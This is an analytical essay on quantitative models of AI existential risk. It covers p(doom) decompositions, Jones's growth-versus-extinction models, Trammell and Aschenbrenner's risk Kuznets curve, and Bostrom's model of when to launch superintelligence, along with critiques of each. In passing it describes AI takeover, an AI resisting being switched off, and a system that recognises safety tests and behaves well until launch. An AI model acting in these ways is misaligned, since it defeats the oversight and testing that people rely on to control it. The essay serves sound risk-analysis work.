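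Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities and two routes to disaster. Let p₁ be the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions. Its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). If they don't, they may go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct (p₄). The total is

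p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a 19% chance of disaster. Setting p₁ to 100%, p₂ and p₃ to 30% and p₄ to 50% gives 20%. These totals are almost equal, but the chance of getting this kind of AI and avoiding disaster is 31% in the first case and about 80% in the second. Two people can therefore agree about the danger but disagree widely about how likely the benefits are. Growiec and Prettner chose these values to match the total risk estimates of well-known people. As far as they know, nobody had asked experts to estimate the probability of each step.

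Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that showing AI could cause extinction requires explaining both how it could cause a global disaster and why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail. They trace several possible routes but decline to give a number for any of them.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that Carlsmith's method produces low numbers almost regardless of the facts, because people like to sound reasonably uncertain about each step and so give answers near 50%. Multiplying three such answers gives 12.5%, and multiplying six gives 1.6%. Soares's own numbers show a milder form of the effect. The same underlying beliefs gave a total of 77% in a three-step version of the argument and 69% in the six-step version.

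Part of the problem is that people forget to raise their estimate of each later failure to account for the earlier ones. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI badly. If it does, each of three failures independently has a 90% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those gives a 12.5% chance of all three. The true chance is 36.5%. Once the first failure has happened, the world is probably one that handles AI badly, so the second has an 82% chance, and after both the third has an 89% chance. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct answer, but few people find it natural to raise their estimates that far.

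Carlsmith acknowledges this bias but replies that some arguments do need many things to be true. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is very unlikely, even if it's described as one event. Carlsmith thinks the argument about AI has at least three separate parts: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is hard, and people fail. A three-step version in the report also comes to about 5%, but Carlsmith kept the two versions consistent on purpose, so the match isn't independent support.

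Soares suggests estimating the chance of survival in the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it requires. If those are 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that survival doesn't strictly require all three. That is right, but catastrophe doesn't strictly require all of its steps either, which is why Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound.

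*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) estimates the risk from AI by considering four ways humanity could survive: AI stops improving for technical reasons, society stops AI development, AI turns out to have safe goals, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. Someone who gives each a 10% chance of working, if the earlier ones have failed, gets a 66% chance of destruction. At 50% each the result is 6.25%, and at 90% it is 0.01%.

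In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung proposes using both methods. Listing routes to disaster gives a lower bound on the risk, because the list will miss some routes. Listing ways to survive gives an upper bound, because that list will also miss some, such as a world in which many rival AI systems keep each other in check. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong.

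This is a useful check, but the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. The supposed upper bound of 6.25% comes from multiplying four answers of 50%, which is the habit Soares warns about. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise argues that someone with no idea about the four layers should expect a higher risk than the simple calculation gives, because the layers are related.

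Fault trees, which engineers use to analyse accidents, avoid part of the problem. They join steps that must all happen with AND and alternative routes with OR, so adding a second route raises the total probability. Engineers can draw a fault tree for a reactor because they know how its parts fit together, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers dispute the structure of AI scenarios as well as the numbers.

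Another approach is to estimate the risk from how often similar events turned out badly, without working through each step. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff uses comparisons including what happened to other species after humans and other newly capable animals arrived, past inventions that seemed threatening, and product defects. These give starting estimates for extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The starting estimates for the share of human resources that AI would control are much higher, from 5% to 60%.

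This method has no long chain to bias its estimate, but the choice of comparison biases it too, and even the type of average changes the result. Freitas-Groff estimates the share of species that die out after a more intelligent one appears at 6.7% with an ordinary weighted average and 0.5% with a geometric one, from the same data.

### What an estimate should state

Two people who give different numbers for AI risk may be disagreeing about any of the six assumptions, or only about definitions. To let others find out which, an estimate of added risk should give:

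- the outcome, such as extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity or a permanent loss of power
- the end date, and whether the estimate assumes that advanced AI arrives
- the baseline without advanced AI, and how much AI raises or lowers each risk in it
- where AI-assisted wars and pandemics count, and whether the risks are independent
- the range of possible deaths, and the years lost per death
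- the size of the benefits, the date they start and who receives them
- a low and a high value for each input, with the evidence for it

For example, someone could assume that advanced AI, if it arrives by 2040, has a 1% to 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. They could also assume that the baseline risk is 7% and that AI will multiply the other risks by 0.8 to 1.2. The formula then gives an added risk of −0.5 to 10.6 percentage points. A critic who thinks AI will make nuclear war more likely can raise the multiplier without disputing the other assumptions.

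*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends a graded set of methods that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell set out in 1996. At level 1, an analyst only identifies the worst case. At level 5, the analyst draws a family of curves that show the probability of each level of harm and how much confidence to place in that probability. A single percentage for "doom" shows neither the range of possible harms nor how much confidence to place in the estimate.

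## Economic models that trade income and lifespan against extinction risk

Comparing added extinction risk with DALYs leaves out income, which AI might raise enormously. To weigh income against survival, economists convert both into one unit. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) does this with a few equations. The acceptable extinction risk ranges from under 1% to more than 90%, depending mostly on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer and whether AI also lengthens life.

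### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone, and whose only choice is how many years, T, to run an AI. While it runs, the AI makes consumption (what people spend on themselves) grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. With growth rate g and yearly risk δ, consumption is multiplied by e^(gT) and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Survivors then keep the higher consumption forever, with no further growth or danger.

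A utility function converts consumption, c, into welfare:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1.

The curvature, γ, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. The constant ū sets the value of being alive relative to death, which counts as zero. Today's average consumption is set to 1.

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

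v(c) = u(c) ÷ [u′(c) × c],

where u′(c) is the welfare from a little more consumption. Jones takes a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption, so v is 6 today.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% (g) but carries a 1% chance (δ) of losing lives worth six times consumption, an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption. The planner should therefore keep running it until the value of life relative to consumption, v(c), rises to g/δ = 10, where the gain and the expected loss are equal.

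With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the calculation goes like this:

1. Since v is 6 today, ū is 6 and v(c) = 6 + ln c.
2. For v to reach 10, ln c must rise to 4, so consumption must grow to e^4, or about 55 times its present level.
3. At 10% a year, that takes 40 years.
4. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on.

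### Why even infinite income may not justify the risk

The result changes just as sharply if extra consumption loses value faster. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 6.9 if consumption rises tenfold, and it can never exceed 7. The value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

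Jones's second model calculates how large a one-off extinction risk is acceptable in exchange for permanently faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner discounts future welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Combined with the death rate, this reduces the weight given to future welfare by 2% a year.

Suppose AI makes consumption infinite overnight. With γ = 2, each person then gets 7 units of welfare a year, or 7/0.02 = 350 in total when discounted at 2% a year. Without AI, annual welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. The 1/c shortfall shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer, so total welfare is 350 − 1/0.04 = 325. The gamble breaks even if the chance of survival is 325/350, or 92.9%, so infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of at most 7.1%.

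| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Most estimates of γ from people's behaviour are above 1, and economists often use 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10% for AI that brings 10% growth.

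Growiec and Prettner get much lower figures than Jones for the same curvature. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, their planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction if utility is logarithmic, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5. Most of the disagreement comes from the value of life. Their results are consistent with starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death, which makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption when γ is 1.5. Using Jones's value of six years of consumption instead raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's value is easier to defend because it reflects what people actually pay for safety, although they make those payments to reduce small risks, not the risk of everyone dying.

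### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality raises the acceptable extinction risk much more than extra growth does, at least when γ is 2 or 3. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones says the acceptable risk jumps from 4% to 25% or more. People gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, but an extra year of life doesn't lose value in this way. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units".

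A calculation that ignores income gives nearly the same answer. With 1% annual mortality and a 1% discount rate, a future of good years is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years today. Halving mortality to 0.5% raises this to 1/0.015 = 66.7 years. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival is 50/66.7, or 75%, so a 25% risk is acceptable. Without discounting, halving mortality would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk would be 50%.

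Halving mortality would double life expectancy only if the risk of death were the same at every age. Because the risk climbs steeply with age, halving it would add only about eight years, so doubling the human lifespan is a far stronger assumption about AI medicine than halving mortality. Without discounting, a person with 40 years left could justify a 17% extinction risk to gain those eight years, compared with 50% if their remaining years doubled to 80.

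Jones also assumes that mortality never improves without AI, but the GBD forecast shows it falling substantially by 2050. If ordinary medicine halved mortality 50 years later than AI did, the acceptable risk in the simple calculation would fall from 25% to about 16%.

### Ordinary growth and the option to wait

The first model also makes AI look good by assuming that income does not grow while the AI is off. Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, adds 2% growth without AI and spreads the extinction risk over time. In one case with almost logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%.

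Houlden then lets the planner pause while researchers make the AI safer. If a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, the value of the future changes by between about -0.4% and +3.3%, depending on the curvature, the discount rate and how much the pause lowers the risk. Houlden also estimated the ideal length of a pause, but announced in August 2025 that a coding error had affected those results.

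Waiting can even increase the danger, because existing systems remain in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the risk saved by a month's pause as

mA − w,

where A is the danger still to come, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger from a month with existing systems. A and w are cumulative hazards, so a hazard of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

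Gan's scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% over 18 months of full-speed development, equivalent to a total hazard of 1.386. At the start, a month of research removes about 8.6% of that hazard while existing systems add 0.002, a net reduction of about 0.117. A 12-month pause then would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. A pause that began after about month 16 would raise the risk, because the systems would already be dangerous and little later risk would remain to be prevented.

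If safety research achieved nothing, m would be zero and a pause would only add danger. Nobody has measured m, so we can use the formula to identify what supporters and opponents of a pause need to argue about, but not to decide who is right.

### How much to spend on safety

Suppose AI is coming anyway. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up roughly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

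In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, without counting any benefit to future generations. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

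These percentages look too high given Jones's own inputs. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, a reduction worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to count ten years of spending as if it cost the same as one year.

Spending at least 1% of GDP on reducing extinction risk could still be justified. Spending 1% for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. That seems achievable if the risk is several percent and the first safety measures are much more effective than later ones.

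### When faster growth could make the world safer

Jones's model has no extinction risk without AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, is already dangerous. If the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. For example, a stage with a 0.1% yearly risk that lasts 100 years has a total risk of 9.5%. Halving that time cuts the total risk to 4.9%, while staying at that stage forever makes catastrophe certain.

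Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly risk as

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety. The exponents α and β set how strongly each affects the risk, and δ̄ sets its overall level. While people are poor, they give up nothing and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so they sacrifice more and the risk falls. The authors call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution.

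In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1 and β is greater than α. The second condition means that putting all the gains from new technology into safety would reduce the risk. In a simulation of the model with γ at 1.5 and a present risk of about 0.1% a year, the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Jumping ahead ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An AI that delivered this jump would therefore improve the odds only if its own one-off risk were below about 1.1%.

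Faster growth can also increase the total risk in this framework, for several reasons:

- **The danger comes from change itself.** If doubling the pace of discovery doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same, because the dangerous period is half as long. If it triples the yearly risk, the total rises by half.
- **Safety doesn't speed up too.** Suppose laws and defences improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this reduces the chance of long-term survival from positive to zero.
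- **Governments respond badly.** The second benefit of growth depends on society actually using its wealth to reduce the risk.

The second problem seems especially relevant to AI, which could improve much faster than the institutions that regulate it. According to a summary, Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* also objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version tied risk to consumption, when technology probably drives the worst risks. The 2024 model addresses this by making technology itself dangerous, but it still depends on a planner who responds well.

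In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. The business newsletter *Strategy* (2PM, 2026) treats the paper as a general argument against slowing down. That doesn't follow, because even if some growth is safer than none, the world could already be growing faster than the safest rate, and pausing one dangerous technology need not stop progress in vaccines or other defences.

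### Who decides and who gains

There is no single planner, and people in different circumstances would choose differently. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's rule gives these limits:

| Person's consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of their own consumption | Highest acceptable yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half the American average | 2.5 | 4% |
| American average | 6 | 1.7% |
| Twice the American average | 13 | 0.8% |

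Poorer people accept more risk in this model because extra income is worth more to them, but only if they receive that income. If the poorer person's consumption grew by 1% a year while others took the rest of the gains, the highest extinction risk that person would accept would fall from 4% to 0.4%.

The people who decide how much AI risk to take may not share other people's limits. Jones notes that AI developers may tolerate more risk than the average person, and Growiec and Prettner add that competition could push leaders to take the risk. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, similarly argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are.

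The planner also knows the yearly risk and can switch the AI off at any time while keeping the income, neither of which is realistic. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. Finding out which is true would therefore be very valuable, but the planner in the model cannot wait for evidence. Stopping after 4.5 years would also do little good if most of the danger came at the start or the AI resisted being switched off.

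### Counting future generations

The main example in Jones's spending model leaves out future generations. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the recommended spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%, though the problem with the costs affects both figures.

*The A.I. Dilemma* counts future people but discounts their welfare. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future values that gain above nearly everything else.

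The acceptable risk of 91% depends heavily on the assumption that mortality never falls without AI. If ordinary medicine halved mortality 50 years later, the acceptable risk would be about 22%.

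## Bostrom's model of launching or delaying superintelligence

Jones's planner weighs income as well as survival. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom mostly leaves income aside and asks when the world should launch superintelligence to give the people alive today the most years of good life. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without superintelligence.

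### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, the only choices are to launch immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

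(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance of failure. The break-even risk is about 97%.

A more general rule allows for life becoming better as well as longer. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly mortality hazard without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. The fraction is the QALYs people can expect now divided by the QALYs they could expect after a success.

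| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row assumes that superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. If quality of life doesn't improve, the break-even risk is then 33%, still well above the 10% chance that LEAP's median expert gave to an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid.

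A commenter on the online version of the paper objected that a 97% chance of killing everyone gives the same expected years as certainly killing 97% of people so the rest can live to 1,400, a deal most people would find horrifying. Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading, because the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises. It ignores fairness and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it also means the 97% figure can't be used as a limit for policy.

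### When waiting is worth it

If researchers can make superintelligence safer, waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone. But people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a constant percentage each year, so that the risk at time t is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt),

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate of safety progress. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time t, are

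E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) ÷ m₁.

The first term is the years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

At the best launch date, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers E. Setting the derivative to zero and simplifying gives

r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

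The left side is the risk that another year of safety work would remove. The right side is the cost of that year. It consists of the people who would die during the year but would have survived the launch, minus a small credit for the ordinary year that people live while they wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the left side is larger. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

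The best wait is the time it takes the risk to fall to that level, or

t* = ln(p₀ ÷ p*) ÷ r.

This matches the formula in Bostrom's Appendix A. If the risk is already below p*, the best choice is to launch at once.

For example, suppose the risk today is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year:

1. The rate r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105.
2. The risk at which to launch is (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105), or 18.6%.
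3. The risk takes ln(0.5 ÷ 0.186) ÷ 0.105 years to fall that far, or 9.4 years.

About 21% of people die during the wait. Even so, the chance that an average person lives to see a successful launch rises from 50% to 64%, and their life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910.

These are some of the best waits in the basic model:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
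| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4, which a commenter identified as a typo.) Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little.

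The flat 2.5% mortality hazard makes these waits too short. With the world's actual death rate of about 0.77% a year, the best wait in the example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. But 20 years is too long, because the people alive today will face higher death rates as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between the two figures.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

People may care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If they discount future years by 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 32.6 years today, and an ordinary 40 years is worth 18.2. This modest change in the assumptions lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%.

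Bostrom also considers what happens if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and if each extra year adds less value than the one before. Adding these assumptions one at a time changes the earlier example as follows:

| Version of the model | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| And life twice as good after success | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
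| And diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner, but even if life became infinitely good, the best wait in this example would be 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting. When life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

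To model the diminishing value of extra years, Bostrom uses the same kind of utility function as Jones, but applies it to discounted QALYs instead of consumption and leaves out the constant. He sets the curvature, γ, to 0.26, a typical value in health economics research. This is only mildly cautious, since someone with this utility function would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their discounted QALYs. Haggstrom would find that absurd, as he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk for a life of 1,000 years. The 0.26 comes from research on ordinary lifespans and health choices, so it is weak evidence about how people would value centuries of extra life.

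### Why the model often favours a short pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety once superintelligence exists, followed by slower gains as the easier problems run out. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it in isolation, change it and use it to help with the research.

In one scenario, the system already exists, and researchers reduce the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that. This removes 30% of the initial risk in the first 3.6 months, 48% by 1.3 years and 60% by 6.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

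All these pauses end exactly when progress slows down, so their length comes mostly from the assumed schedule, for which there is no data. The more general point is convincing, though. If a month of research is much more productive once the system exists, that is the best time to pause.

The same reasoning can favour speeding up development before the system is built. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 50%, and safety work would cut it by only 5% a year until then. If the decision-maker could skip those five years, the best choice in the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, the model assumes that the later burst of progress would be just as large even if the earlier work had been rushed. A company that had rushed might have fewer safety researchers, worse tools and rivals close behind.

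Bostrom's model of safety tests has a similar weakness. It assumes that a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, so repeated failures reveal a very dangerous system. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until launch would pass far more often than the model assumes. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and delays the launch by about 14 months. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years but raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points.

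A pause could also go wrong in practice. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom is most sympathetic to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, since such a pause ends automatically when they catch up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, much less than the 1.3-year pause that is often best in the model. A longer pause would probably need governments to agree, which increases the danger of cheating or of a permanent ban.

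A commenter replied that most of these are problems with a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That is true of several of the problems, but governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed.

### Does the result depend on living to 1,400?

Bostrom admits that the life expectancy of 1,400 years is somewhat arbitrary, and some commenters thought it far too low. Once the model includes discounting, a much longer life makes little difference. At 3% a year, an infinite life is worth 33.3 years today, compared with 32.6 for a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

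Whether superintelligence would cure ageing at all matters much more. If a successful launch had a one-in-ten chance of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise added 20 years, the average life expectancy would be 194 years. The break-even risk without discounting would then be 79%, compared with 17% if superintelligence only halved the risk of death at every age.

The average also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only about 3,000 billionaires got it, as one commenter suggested might happen, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours and the break-even risk would be roughly one in 80,000. That case is extreme, and cheap medicines usually spread. But if a tenth of humanity got the treatment, the break-even risk would still be 77%, and everyone would bear it, including the nine-tenths who gained nothing. Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about who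 would benefit.

### If safety stalls or ordinary medicine improves

If safety research doesn't reduce the risk, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately unless the risk is above 97%, because people would die during the delay and the launch would be no safer. With 3% discounting and a 50% risk, the best choice is never to launch if safety never improves, and to wait 29 years if the risk falls by 1% a year. Slow safety progress is therefore a reason to launch sooner only if the risk is already low enough to accept.

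Waiting would also lead to fewer deaths if death rates fell for reasons other than superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, ordinary medicine slows age-related decline by 90% within five years, so fifty years of waiting would lead to no more deaths than about ten years at current death rates. In the scenario where the system already exists, if mortality fell immediately to the level that superintelligence would bring, the best pause at a 50% risk would increase from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

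A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it could change the answer greatly. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This is a real gap, but the ordinary progress in the GBD forecast wouldn't change the model's result much. If mortality dropped by 26% immediately, instead of gradually by 2050, the best wait in the basic example would rise from 9.4 years to 11.8. Only a treatment that greatly slowed ageing would justify waiting for decades.

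Near-superintelligent systems could also make the world more dangerous before launch, for example by helping people build biological weapons, which would shorten the optimal pause. Bostrom considers a sudden rise in deaths at that stage more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need long trials and time to reach people.

### The old, the young and the worst-off

A single launch date can't suit everyone. In the basic example, someone with a constant 10% yearly risk of dying would want to wait about four months and someone with a 0.4% risk about 27 years, so an average of their preferences would suit neither.

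Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives has roughly no net effect on when people want superintelligence launched. Grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier launch for their parents' sake. These effects could cancel on average, but the paper gives no evidence that they do.

Some ethical views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that these views favour an earlier launch, because sick, poor and old people have less to lose and less time to wait. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people don't have more remaining years on average than people in rich countries. The argument depends on the worst-off receiving the benefits, and several economic projections suggest they might not.

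Whether to launch or delay also depends on what makes someone badly off. If people are worse off the fewer years they have left, the old get more weight. On the view that 70 years is a full life, the young have the stronger claim, because a failed launch would kill them before they had one. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because very old people often value their lives highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life after 70 has value, but it is compatible with thinking it worse to die at 20 than at 80.

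### Who has consented?

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent, and Haggstrom calls the paper's failure to discuss consent "shockingly elitist". Haggstrom asks only that a solid majority agree, because requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban.

In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, and that the people who make the decision probably won't have ideal legitimacy anyway. The first point is right, and voters would need this kind of analysis to give informed consent. But it doesn't answer the objection to acting on the analysis without asking voters.

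Consent matters even more because people want things that QALYs don't measure. They may want humanity to continue after their deaths, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees that such preferences exist and suggests AI might help people understand the world better.

### Existing people and future people

The model uses a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the welfare of people who might exist later, so the two views differ most in how they judge extinction, which would prevent those people from existing.

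Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, argued from an impersonal view that delaying advanced technology would lose an enormous amount of value. A huge population could one day live happily across the reachable universe, and each year of delay loses a year of those lives. But extinction would lose all of them, so Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed.

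For example, suppose humanity could live well for a billion years with a constant population. A ten-year delay would lose ten of those years, or one part in 100 million, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point. A reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

In 2003, Bostrom thought that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of this conclusion. In his 2026 model, delaying superintelligence to make it safer is still worthwhile, but usually only for months or years, because few people alive today would survive a very long delay.

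Even a little concern for future people makes the wait before launch much longer. A commenter reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With an initial 20% risk of extinction that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. By the model's formula, the longer wait lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people can still expect to live another 1,008 years.

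Critics also argued that earlier generations reasoning this way would have gambled humanity's future on any small chance of immortality. Defenders answered that people mostly care about themselves and those they know, and that counting trillions of possible people makes everyone alive today almost irrelevant. Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics. Haggstrom still objects that Bostrom published this half of the analysis first, and that the other half may come too late to influence the decision.

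### Thorstad's challenge

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) disputes the huge numbers behind the impersonal argument. He starts from a 2013 paper in which Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Thorstad accepts the multiplication but thinks such calculations mislead in three ways.

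They treat the risk over the whole future as something people today can change. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach the end of Bostrom's scenario. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk at 15% to 20% for this century alone.

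They also leave out the dangers that remain after humanity avoids one. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity would complete only about four more centuries on average, even if the Earth could support many more.

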